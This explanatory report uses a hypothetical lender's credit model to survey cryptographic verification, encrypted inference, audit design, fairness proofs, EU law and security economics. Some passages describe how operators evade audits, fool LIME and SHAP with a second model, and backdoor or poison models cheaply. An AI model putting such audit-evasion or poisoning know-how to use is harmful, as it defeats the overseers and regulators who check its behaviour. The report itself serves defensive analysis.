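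The helper must not collude with either server, or it could give away the random numbers. The two servers must not collude either, since together they can reconstruct everything. If both servers belonged to the lender, the applicant would have no privacy.

### Checking robustness without revealing the model

An auditor may want to know whether a tiny change to an application would reverse the decision. For the lender's model, changing every standardised value by at most ε can move the score by at most ε × (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.4) = 3.4ε. The applicant with a score of −0.14 stays declined if ε is 0.04, but could reach +0.03 if ε is 0.05. For a neural network, the calculation has to bound the change at every layer, which normally requires seeing the weights.

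*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses two-party computation to check whether a model's decision is robust. In its system, SecureCROWN, one party holds the network and the other holds the input. The data owner learns only a lower limit on the model's margin. A positive limit proves that the decision is robust, while any other result is inconclusive.

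The check took between 0.1 and 200.5 seconds on a Xeon processor using four threads, depending on the neural network and the simulated connection between the parties. Small classifiers of handwritten digits, with up to three layers of 256 neurons, took at most 9.9 seconds. A ten-layer classifier of colour photographs took 151 to 200.5 seconds and generated 604 MB of traffic. These times exclude preparing fresh random numbers for each check, which took another 71 seconds and 31 GB for the largest network.

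Raising the connection delay from 40 to 60 milliseconds added only about 5% to the running time, which suggests that the processor did most of its work between messages. SecureCROWN gave the same verdict as an ordinary check in every test. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small constant they add to prevent division by zero could change a verdict when the margin is very close to 0.

### What encrypted models cost

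The lender's model needs so little arithmetic that Paillier encryption should take well under a second on an ordinary computer. Larger models are much slower:

| Task | Method | Hardware and connection | Time |
|--|--|--|--|
| Robustness check of a small digit classifier | Two-party | Xeon, four threads; local or long-distance network | 0.1 to 9.9 s |
| BERT-Base reads 128 tokens | Homomorphic | One H100 / eight H100s | 15.0 s / 4.94 s |
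| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Homomorphic | One H100 / eight H100s | 94.5 s / 25.3 s |
| GPT-2 small writes one token | Homomorphic | One H100 | 544 s, after 4,630 s for the prompt |
| Llama-2-7B reads 131 tokens and writes one | Two-party | A100; local / long-distance network | 22.1 s / 22.2 s |

The robustness check does more work than a single classification, so it overstates the cost of simply running the classifier.

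The figures for BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million weights, and Llama-3-8B come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its software ran an existing encrypted version of BERT in 24.6 seconds on one A100, compared with the 602 seconds that the encrypted version's developers reported in 2025. Better software can therefore still greatly reduce running time on the same type of card. Encryption also need not reduce accuracy. In *Cerium* (2025), encrypted BERT scored 69.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as the unencrypted model.

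A model like BERT could rate a short letter from a loan applicant in 15 seconds, which is fast enough for a lending decision. Writing a reply is harder because the server has to choose each word without learning what it is. Kanpak and Unat's system processes the entire vocabulary for each word it chooses, so the user can go offline after sending the prompt. Having the user decrypt each word and send it back encrypted instead saves only 2.2% of the server's time and would keep the user online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens.

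The slowest step varies between systems. Kanpak and Unat's server refreshes ciphertexts 1,072 times per token, which takes almost three quarters of the 544 seconds. In *MOAI* (2026), multiplying matrices takes about three quarters of the time for one layer of Llama-3-8B, and refreshing takes about 14%. A chip that sped up refreshing alone would help the first system far more than the second.

Researchers have designed chips for encrypted calculation, including BTS and ARK in 2022, but both teams simulated the performance of their chips without manufacturing them. You et al. favour ordinary GPUs because they are programmable and need no custom manufacturing. Because GPU software is improving quickly, a buyer should compare any new chip with the latest GPU results rather than with a CPU.

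### Secret but not necessarily correct

Homomorphic encryption hides the application from the server, but it doesn't stop the server from running a different calculation. The server could use the altered weight of 0.1, and the applicant would decrypt +0.01 with no sign that anything was wrong. The server could also falsify the result without changing the model. If it multiplied the encrypted result, 589, by 526, an encryption of 15, it would get 1,114 modulo 1,225, which decrypts to +1 instead of −14.

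Fan and colleagues, like Kanpak and Unat, assume that the server follows its instructions but may try to learn private information from the data it handles. With CKKS, the small errors in a decrypted result can reveal the secret key, so an applicant shouldn't send the exact decrypted score back to the lender.

Some multi-party systems detect cheating by attaching secret check values to every part, but this adds a lot of time and network traffic, and SecureCROWN doesn't do it. To estimate the overhead, Song and colleagues ran one robustness check with a general-purpose tool. Protection against cheating increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 TB. SecureCROWN's own version of the check, without that protection, took 4.3 seconds and 113 MB, so a specialised design with protection might need far less time and traffic than the general tool.

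Even a system that detects cheating only ensures that the servers compute correctly with the weights they receive. To show that these are the approved weights, the computation must also check them against the published commitment, or the lender must add a proof of correct computation.

### Test questions that the server can't recognise

A server that can't read its input can't tell a real application from a test, so an applicant could check the server by sending nine test applications with published scores along with the real one, all encrypted. If the server used the wrong weight for years at address, the test scores would differ from the published ones. But a server that falsified one of the ten scores at random would have a one in ten chance of falsifying the real one, and nobody would notice because all the test scores would be correct.

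*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in the encrypted prompt and sets the model's attention so that the test tokens and the real ones don't affect each other. The user then compares the model's output for the test tokens with a list of correct outputs. A 100-token prompt has 176,851 possible sets of positions for the test tokens, so the server is very unlikely to guess the right one.

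The outputs identified the model well in unencrypted tests, where the total difference between two honest runs was at most about 11 and a single step of further training produced a difference of at least 471. Pal and colleagues recommend accepting differences of up to 15 or 20. That limit may be too strict for homomorphic encryption, because the total covers about 385,000 numbers for a Llama model. An error of 0.0001 in each, roughly what Fan and colleagues measured for a single CKKS operation, would add up to about 38. The list of correct outputs might therefore have to come from the approximate version of the model that the server runs.

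Three test tokens don't protect the rest of the prompt. A server that skips one token at random in a 100-token prompt avoids all three test tokens 97% of the time. In a second version, the user also adds one of 100 secret patterns to the real tokens, and a small trained program identifies the pattern from the output with about 99% accuracy. A cheating server has a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. But if the program's errors were independent and the user required a match at all 128 positions, an honest server would fail about 72% of the time, so a practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches.

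The proposal also assumes that the model's weights are public and that someone trustworthy has prepared the list of outputs and trained the recognition program. When it uses multi-party computation, it fails if all the servers collude. Its guarantee is statistical, which is weaker than a cryptographic proof.

Pal and colleagues presented their method as a faster alternative to such proofs. It took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, but newer proof systems such as Sable have removed that speed advantage. Unlike Sable, their method hides the prompt from the servers. It is therefore mainly useful to people who already use encrypted computation and also want some assurance about the answer.

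## Showing that one approved rule was applied to everyone

The applicant with five years at the current address gets a letter that says "declined". They may suspect that the lender itself uses a harsher rule for some customers, or that it changed the rule after reading the application.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll and six co-authors, proposed a way for a lender to prove that it applied one approved rule to everyone, without revealing the rule.

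### Three commitments and a proof

For the lender, the proposal would work like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its whole decision rule, including the weights, averages, threshold and code. It does this somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and another to the outcome.
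3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome.
4. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the commitments, and can check that the contents match what the lender published.

The applicant checks the proof and confirms that it refers to the commitment in the newspaper. If the lender also lets applicants open the commitment to their own data, the applicant can confirm that the committed value is five years. The applicant then knows that the approved rule leads to a refusal in this case.

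Now suppose that the lender secretly lowers the fourth weight from 0.4 to 0.1. As in the first example, this costs the applicant with a below-average income and a long stay at one address (14 years) a loan, because the score falls from +0.2 to −0.1. The lender can't easily hide the change:

- If it keeps the published commitment, it can't produce a valid proof of the refusal, because the committed weights lead to an approval.
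- If it commits to the altered weights, the new commitment differs from the one in the newspaper.
- If it records ten years at the address instead of 14, the approved weights give −0.07 and the proof is valid. But the applicant can open the commitment to the data and see the false entry.

The same change gets a loan for the applicant with five years at the current address, who is then unlikely to complain. Kroll and his co-authors point out that we can't rely on people who check only their own decisions to expose favours. Someone else has to check the proofs for all decisions, and they can do this without seeing anyone's data because the public log contains only commitments and proofs.

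A lender could still refuse to open a commitment in court, or claim to have lost the key. The court could then assume that the contents would have hurt the lender's case, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

### Procedural regularity

Kroll and his co-authors call the property that this scheme protects procedural regularity. It has four parts:

- The lender used the same rule for every decision.
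- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew who would apply.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random numbers that the rule uses.

A lender can meet all four conditions with a bad rule. Suppose recent immigrants have average finances but only two years at their address. They score −0.2, so the lender declines all of them, while people with the same finances and eight years at their address score +0.2 and get loans. The lender applies one rule to everyone, and every proof is valid. A rule that looks general can even target one person, since a postcode, gender and birth month together may identify someone. Someone independent therefore has to examine the rule before the lender commits to it.

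Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objected that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in social processes rather than in the code. Kroll and his co-authors largely concede this, saying that the tools for preventing discrimination are less robust than those for procedural regularity, and that policymakers first have to define what they want to prevent. Once they have, a proof can show that a model meets some definitions, such as that a score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. The lender's model passes that test because it doesn't use gender, but it would still put women at a disadvantage if they moved house more often than men.

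Procedural regularity also doesn't make a rule accurate, since a rule with a wrong weight can still be applied to everyone. It doesn't explain decisions either. The proof deliberately hides the weights, so the declined applicant doesn't learn that a short stay at the address lowered the score by 0.20.

False data can pass unnoticed too. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly reported a missed payment, so the lender used a value of 0.2 for missed payments when the correct value was 0. The score should have been +0.10, but the lender can still produce a valid proof that the false data lead to a refusal. The commitment to the data still helps the applicant find the error and show that the lender relied on it.

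Rules that include random choices need more care. Suppose the lender's rule gives loans to a random tenth of the applicants who score between −0.2 and 0, to find out whether they repay. An employee who controls the random numbers can keep drawing until a friend gets a loan, which takes ten draws on average. Any result is consistent with the rule, so nobody can show that the loan was improper.

Kroll and his co-authors recommend using a random seed that the lender can't control, as they do for training. The lender could form this seed by combining its own committed number with a number that the applicant writes on the form and an identifier such as a social security number. This protects an honest applicant from the lender. But if an employee told a friend the lender's secret number, the friend could try different numbers until one won, then write that number on the form. Adding a number that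 a trusted outsider draws after applications close would prevent this.

Kroll and his co-authors used the lottery through which the US State Department awards 50,000 visas a year as their test case. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. Programming errors led to incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants also suspected the government of choosing the winners, a suspicion that could expose winners to reprisals as supposed collaborators. They proposed that the department commit to its software and all the applications, and get a random seed from a source it doesn't control, such as a public ceremony. Even then, the department could add fake entries and give a winning place to anyone it liked. Preventing that is harder, and the paper refers readers to research on secure voting.

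### Audits that the operator can recognise

Without such proofs, an auditor usually sends the lender test applications and examines the answers. This works badly if the lender can tell which applications are tests. Volkswagen, for example, designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, instead of filtering out scams systematically.

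An operator may need to change very few answers to pass. Suppose a regulator allows the approval rates of two groups to differ by at most 10 percentage points, and the auditor sends 200 test applications from each group. The lender's model would approve 120 from one group and 98 from the other, a gap of 11 points. The lender changes two refusals in the second group to approvals, and the gap falls to 10. In general, the smallest number of changes is

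(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

rounded up, which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the smaller group had only 40 people, one change would be enough.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that if the auditor has only the interface that the operator provides for audits, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness limit. The audit then shows that the interface complies, but not that the service does.

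The auditor therefore needs some outside knowledge. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who already have some idea of the right answers. According to Godinot and colleagues, these auditors can expose manipulation as long as the operator doesn't know exactly what they know.

It also helps the auditor if the operator can't change an answer after giving it. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) examines this case. The auditor can then ask how much the approval gap could vary among all the models that fit the answers so far. If the auditor knows that the lender's model is linear, five well-chosen exact scores determine every other score. A large neural network is so flexible that the auditor may learn little from 400 answers about how it treats everyone else.

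Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test applications among others. The lender and the auditor agree on, say, 2,000 applications, and the lender commits to its answers to all of them. The auditor then fetches 400 of the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading database entries without the database's owner learning which ones were read. For a small database, each retrieval takes about a millisecond.

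The lender now has to change answers throughout the 2,000. By the researchers' formula, 220 changes would give it a 95% chance of passing. Their proof shows only that 220 is enough, although they present it as the number needed. Ordinary sampling arithmetic suggests that about 80 would do, which is still far more than two. If the auditor already knows the true outcomes of five test applications from real customers' letters, the chance that at least one of them exposes the lender rises from 2.5% to about 18% with 80 changes, or 44% with 220.

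In calculations based on data about credit card clients, criminal defendants and online hate speech, hiding the tests often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance remained very small for the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases. A sample of 400 is also too small to measure such a narrow excess. A lender with a true gap of 11 points would pass by luck about 40% of the time without changing anything.

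All of these methods assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who pool their results, one of whom may work for the operator. A zero-knowledge proof can show that this auditor did the calculation correctly, but not that the numbers it was based on came from the model.

### Explanations that hide the real rule

An operator can also deceive people with a false explanation, a practice known as fairwashing. Suppose the lender declines everyone from a certain postcode, where most people are students who move often. It could tell them the reason was their short time at the address. That explanation fits nearly all the refusals, so each applicant would find it plausible.

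Independent explanation software doesn't necessarily reveal which rule a lender applied to real applicants. LIME, a widely used program, makes many randomly altered copies of an application, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores. SHAP, another program, replaces some of the facts in an application with substitute values to estimate how much each fact contributed to the score. These altered copies often look unlike any real application, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Dylan Slack and colleagues, 2020) shows how to exploit the difference. A lender could train a second model to recognise the copies, then apply a biased rule to real applications and a harmless one to the copies, so that the explanation would describe the harmless rule.

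A commitment doesn't prevent this trick, because the lender can commit to a rule that already contains the switch, and all its proofs would still be valid. The auditor would have to examine the rule itself or base the explanation on real applications.

### Proofs of fairness

Instead of relying on test answers, an auditor can ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets a stated definition of fairness.

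*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate with the decision. The certificate states a distance, and anyone within that distance of the customer on the ordinary facts should get the same decision, whatever their gender or other sensitive characteristics. For the lender's model, the distance is the size of the score divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The first applicant's distance would be 0.14 / 1.8, or about 0.078 standard deviations.

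FairProof's algorithm calculates a margin for each gender and reports the smaller one. As printed, it doesn't check that the two decisions are the same, although its definition of fairness requires this. Suppose the committed rule added 0.2 to every man's score. A woman with the first applicant's facts would score −0.14, with a margin of 0.078, and a man with the same facts would score +0.06, with a margin of 0.033. The algorithm would report 0.033 even though the two decisions differ. A customer should therefore also ask for proof that the decisions match.

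*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) deals with fairness between groups. It is designed to stop a lender from proving fairness on unusually easy test data, or from using one model for the audit and another for customers. The lender first proves that its committed model is fair on its own data set. Each customer then gives the auditor a commitment to the application, so the lender can't alter the record later. At the audit, the lender proves that the model was also fair to the real applicants, and that a random sample of decisions came from the committed model.

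Sampling can miss a few altered decisions, so this method is better at showing how the lender treats groups than at protecting an individual applicant. The method also requires each application to include the sensitive characteristic, which a lender may not collect.

*FairZK* (2025) measures fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on any particular data set. In a simple version for the lender, if two groups have the same average finances but one has stayed at its addresses three years longer on average, their average scores differ by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Such a proof is about the weights, so the lender still has to show that it used those weights to make its decisions. Someone also has to vouch for the averages.

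| System | What it proves | Model tested | Time |
|--|--|--|--|
| FairProof | People similar to one customer get the same decision | Networks with six to ten hidden neurons | About 70 seconds per customer on the German Credit data |
| OATH | Groups get similar outcomes | Logistic regression | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus an average of 0.005 seconds per decision for the audit |
| OATH | The same | Network with 42.5 million weights | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus an average of 9.7 seconds per decision |
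| FairZK | A fairness measure based on the weights and summary data | Model with 47 million weights | 343 seconds for one proof |

Franzese and colleagues report that OATH is 1,343 times as fast as FairProof on a network with 130 weights, but the two systems prove different kinds of fairness. Yadav and colleagues also tested FairProof on data about income and credit card defaults. They warn that it may be impractical for very large models, and they didn't implement the commitment that would tie all the certificates to one model.

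*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZKAudit, which lets an auditor request any calculation on the training data and weights. The model's owner returns the result with a proof tied to published hashes of the data and weights. The auditor learns the result and the model's architecture, but not the weights or the data.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attacks including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

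These duties only partly help an applicant who distrusts the lender. The security requirement in Article 15 concerns unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system, not a lender that alters its own. Logs are more useful, but Article 12 doesn't say how to protect them from the company that keeps them.

The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as access to essential services, including credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The lender therefore has until December 2027 to comply.

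The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on how far that right goes. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was in fact good.

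The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says customers must get an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it doesn't have to reveal the algorithm itself, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must disclose that information to a court or supervisory authority, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The court or authority then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

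This resembles the last step of the proposal in *Accountable Algorithms*, in which a court, but not the public, sees the rule. But a judge who receives a formula from the company may have no independent way to tell whether the company used it on the day of the refusal. A commitment made before the refusal, with a proof for the decision, would settle that. In a case like CK's, a commitment to the score could also show whether the customer and the phone company received the same score.

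Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires companies to publish commitments or supply zero-knowledge proofs, and no other law appears to. If the lender never made a commitment, a court can still order it to hand over its records but can't use a commitment to check them.

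## What the protections cost and when they pay

No law requires the lender to publish commitments or proofs, so it has to decide whether they are worth the money. The lender pays some costs once, such as the staff time to set up signing keys, connect a new system or pass a certification. It pays others with every decision, for computing time, electricity and hardware. Delay, lost accuracy and dependence on one vendor are drawbacks that don't appear on a bill. To compare all of these, suppose the lender handles one million applications a year.

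### A budget for the small model

Nearly all of the cost of protecting the five-number model is staff time. Nobody seems to have published how long these measures take to set up, so both the number of staff days and the rate of $800 a day are assumptions.

| Measure | Setup (assumed) | Running cost per year |
|--|--|--|
| Signing the model and checking it at every load | 5 days, $4,000 | Close to nothing |
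| Rerunning every decision | 3 days, $2,400 | Under $1 |
| Confidential virtual machine with a key server | 15 days, $12,000 | About $74 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every decision | 40 days, $32,000 | About $1,100 |

The $74 is based on Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, which lists a surcharge for AMD SEV-SNP of about 0.28 cents an hour per virtual processor and 0.04 cents an hour per gigabyte of memory. The lender would need perhaps two processors and 8 GB. Amazon Web Services charges 10% extra for the same feature on shared machines and nothing on a machine reserved for one customer. The figure for proofs assumes 20 seconds per proof on a computer that rents for 20 cents an hour.

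If the lender will show the auditor its weights, rerunning every decision is an exact check and the cheapest option to set up. Proofs cost about $31,000 more in the first year, but they also let people who aren't allowed to see the weights, such as applicants, check decisions.

### A budget for a language model

Suppose the lender uses Qwen2.5-32B, the open-weight model from the Sable tests, and it reads 4,096 tokens per application. Solberg's software takes 1.86 seconds to process these and produce a short answer, so a million applications take about 520 GPU hours. Loan decisions can wait until morning, so the lender could rent one GPU for about an hour and a half each night.

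Spheron's *Azure H100 Pricing 2026*, from a company that sells GPU time itself, gives rents from $2.91 to $12.29 an hour for an H100. VPSBenchmarks' *NC40ads H100 v5 GPU Plan by Microsoft Azure* lists an ordinary machine with one H100 at $6.98 an hour. The budget uses that price for running the model and assumes that an H100 is about as fast as the card in Solberg's tests.

| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
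|--|--|--|
| Running the model | $3,600 | 520 hours at $6.98 |
| Checking the signature every night | Under $20 | 12 to 24 seconds per check |
| Confidential computing | $760 to $930 | Surcharge of $1.15 an hour, and 4% to 8% more time |
| Proofs for a random 1% of applications | $640 | 6.4 cents each |
| Proofs for every application | $64,000 | 6.4 cents each |
| Storing all the proofs for a year | $34,000 | 141 TB at an assumed 2 cents per GB per month |

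Confidential computing turns out to cost more than its small slowdown suggests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an independent study, found that an H100 lost between 4.4% and 7.5% of its speed, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the loss on the newer H200 also shrinks as batches and inputs grow. A lender with its own servers would pay only for that lost time. A cloud customer also pays the surcharge, which at Google Cloud's rates comes to $1.15 an hour for an H100 machine with 40 virtual processors and 320 GB of memory. Together they add a fifth to a quarter to the cost of running the model. (This combines one cloud's surcharge with another's basic price, so it is only a rough guide.)

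A proof costs 6.4 cents if a GPU rents for $2.50 an hour. Proving every application would keep about three GPUs busy all year. If each GPU draws 600 watts, a proof uses about 15 watt-hours of electricity, which is included in the rent. If only the auditor sees the proofs, the lender can prove four applications together, which lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per application, or $44,000 a year.

These prices apply to a model with public weights. If the lender had fine-tuned the model privately, a million Sable proofs a year would leak enough information to reconstruct it in about a week. FlashProve hides the weights, and its price depends on batching. *Maverick* (2026) cites 58.8 seconds for a single proof on an H100, which costs 11 cents at $6.98 an hour. In batches of 24, each proof takes about 9 seconds and costs 2 cents. But those proofs cover only 1,024 tokens of input, too few for the lender's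 applications. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that reported proving costs are not directly comparable, because systems differ in hardware, security level and input length.

Companies that sell proofs as a service don't seem to publish list prices yet. The market is very young; the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in initial funding only in August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

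### What $640 no longer guarantees

Proofs for every application would expose even a single altered decision. With proofs for only a random 1% of applications, a single altered decision has a 99% chance of going undetected. The auditor then has a 63% chance of catching someone who alters 100 decisions and a 99% chance of catching someone who alters 459.

The smaller sum is therefore enough to detect a switched model, which would probably change thousands of decisions, but not to detect an employee who approves loans for a few friends.

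The other 990,000 applicants get no proof unless the lender produces one later, when someone contests a decision. If 2% of applicants did so, the proofs would cost another $1,280 a year. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) deals with proofs that an AI company has billed its customers correctly. Leaving those proofs until the audit cut the wait during each request from 1.20 seconds to less than 0.01, but the total work stayed about the same. The reduction in computing came from proving fewer requests.

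### Costs that don't appear on the bill

Lost accuracy could easily cost more than the proofs. Sable proves an integer version of the model, which is slightly less accurate than the original. Suppose, for illustration, that this version approved one more bad loan per 10,000 applications, and that each bad loan lost $5,000. The lender would lose $500,000 a year, almost eight times the price of proving everything. Sampling wouldn't reduce this loss, because a lender that doesn't know which applications the auditor will pick has to run the integer version on all of them. The lender can't work out the size of the loss from general test scores, so it should compare the two versions on its own past loans before it looks at GPU prices.

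The integer version is also slower, taking 1.86 seconds per application, while fast ordinary software would need about 1.06. Being ready to produce proofs therefore adds about $1,500 a year to the cost of running the model.

Confidential machines are harder to manage and debug because their memory is closed to the cloud company's support staff as well as to intruders. AWS gives 14 days' notice before it services a shared SEV-SNP machine, and the customer has to restart the machine by hand. According to the Chinese edition of AWS's documentation, customers can't hibernate the machine or turn SEV-SNP off once it's on. Ordinary tuning can also increase the performance loss from these protections. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, a processor setting that normally speeds up machine learning raised that loss under Intel TDX from about 5% to 42%.

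Confidential computing also limits the choice of hardware. According to *From clicks to clusters*, Google Cloud offers its confidential H100 in one machine type and three zones. Song points out that a check designed for such GPUs doesn't work for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Models that need several machines are affected most. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, confidential GPU machines could exchange only 3 GB of data per second, compared with 40 GB for ordinary ones.

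A small lender may not need a confidential GPU. In tests of a model with 7 billion weights, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected ordinary processor when handling a few short requests at a time. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Longer inputs also favoured the GPU, so it is probably the better choice for inputs of 4,096 tokens.

### The most a measure is worth

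A measure is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it removes. The expected loss is the yearly probability of a successful attack multiplied by the damage. If an attack would cost the lender $5 million, and a measure lowers its probability from 2% to 0.5%, the measure removes

(0.02 − 0.005) × $5,000,000 = $75,000 a year

and the lender should pay no more than that. By this rule, proofs for every application would just pay for themselves at $64,000, but not if the lender also stored them all, for a total of $98,000.

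The calculation changes once the lender has other protections. Suppose confidential computing had already lowered the probability from 2% to 0.8% for less than $1,000. Proofs that lowered it to 0.5% would remove only $15,000 of expected loss, far less than they cost. The lender should therefore start with the protection that removes the most expected loss per dollar, and recalculate after each purchase.

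### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a general model of this choice in 2002. Let v be the probability of a successful attack without further spending, L the loss, and S(z, v) the probability that remains after the lender spends z. The net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers S, the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of formulas for S, they proved that this amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the initial expected loss vL.

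One formula from those families is S = v / (1 + z / 25,000), where the 25,000 is chosen so that $75,000 lowers the probability from 2% to 0.5%:

| Spending | Remaining probability | Expected loss removed | Net benefit |
|--|--|--|--|
| $0 | 2% | $0 | $0 |
| $25,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.67% | $66,667 | $16,667 |
| $75,000 | 0.5% | $75,000 | $0 |

The lender does best by spending $25,000, a quarter of the initial expected loss of $100,000. Spending $75,000 would leave it no better off than spending nothing, because the last $50,000 would remove only $25,000 of expected loss.

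The 37% bound assumes that the lender can spend any amount it likes, but some measures, such as a key server, can't be bought in part. If the only measure available costs $60,000 and lowers the probability to 0.5%, the lender gains $15,000 by buying it, even though it costs 60% of the expected loss. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the model to a planned Japanese scheme that awards companies stars for their security, so part of the benefit arrives only when a company reaches the next star. In the paper's simulations, generous subsidies for the lowest rank could leave companies content to stay there.

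The bound can fail even when spending is flexible. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a formula that meets all the original assumptions but makes it best to spend nearly 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure close to 100%. In that case, each dollar removes almost as much risk as the one before until the threat is gone.

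Gordon and Loeb's model also treats attacks as a hazard that doesn't depend on attackers' decisions. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a defender facing an attacker who also makes rational choices should generally spend substantially more than the optimal amount in that model.

Finally, the lender's $5 million leaves out other people's losses from an attack. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of the model that includes them. If wrongly declined applicants would lose another $5 million, the measure in the example would be worth up to $150,000 in total, but the lender would still pay at most $75,000. A lender that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to buy too little protection.

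### Deciding without good probabilities

The probabilities of attack are the least reliable numbers in these estimates. Maryland Smith Research (2026) lists "extreme uncertainty in estimating breach probability" among the difficulties for cybersecurity in general. The probability of an attack on a model is even harder to estimate, because most known attacks are researchers' demonstrations, and a lender whose altered model approves some loans it should have rejected may never find out.

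Even perfect records might not help much in estimating the probability of an attack. Suppose someone watched 100 similar lenders for a year and saw no attacks. That would happen 61% of the time if each lender's annual probability of being attacked were 0.5%, and 13% of the time if it were 2%, so it would be only modest evidence for the lower figure.

The lender can instead divide a measure's cost by the possible loss to find the smallest reduction in the yearly probability of an attack that would justify it. Signing, at $4,000 in the first year, has to lower that probability by only 0.08 percentage points, which means preventing one attack every 1,250 years. Proofs for every application have to lower it by 1.28 points, or one attack every 78 years. Even if the lender doesn't know the true probability, it can be fairly confident that signing meets its threshold and much less confident that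 full proofs do.

### What attackers pay

Researchers often publish what their attacks cost, so those figures are easier to find:

| Attack | Cost of the attack | Defence | Cost of the defence |
|--|--|--|--|
| Copying an income-prediction model through its answers | 15 cents | Answering only yes or no | No money, but applicants learn less |
| Adding a backdoor to an open-weight model | Under $50 | Comparing it with the developer's signed original | Seconds of hashing |
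| Poisoning fine-tuning data with ten examples | Under $100 | Limiting how much the model can change a score | Little money, but a less useful model |
| Stealing an attestation key with an interposer | Under $1,000 | Keeping the server in a third party's guarded building | The rent |
| Recovering the last layer of a commercial language model | $2,000 (estimate) | Forbidding two features in the same query | Inconvenience for some customers |

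These sums leave out the attacker's skill, time and risk of arrest. The defences in the table don't always make an attack expensive. In one study, limiting the model to yes-or-no answers multiplied the number of queries needed by about 50, which would raise the cost of a 15-cent attack to only $7.50.

An attacker also needs only one way in. Proofs that cost the lender $64,000 a year would still confirm every decision of a model that someone had poisoned for $100. The lender should usually protect itself against the cheapest attacks before making an expensive attack more expensive.

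### Which measures to combine

Signing protects the stored file and confidential computing protects the running copy, so they work well together. Error-correcting memory and repeated hash checks overlap more, but both add little overhead, and only the hash checks detect deliberate changes.

Confidential computing and sampled proofs also cover each other's gaps, because they fail for different reasons. Someone with a stolen attestation key can forge a report, but can't produce a valid proof of a wrong decision. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a design for running AI models on blockchains, uses trusted hardware for every request and adds proofs for a share ρ of them. The cost of checking a request is then roughly

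cost of attestation + ρ × cost of a proof

The share of decisions proved can depend on what is at stake. The design requires no proof for a query worth one cent but always requires one for an automated trade worth $1,000. The lender could prove 1% of its ordinary decisions and every decision on its largest loans.

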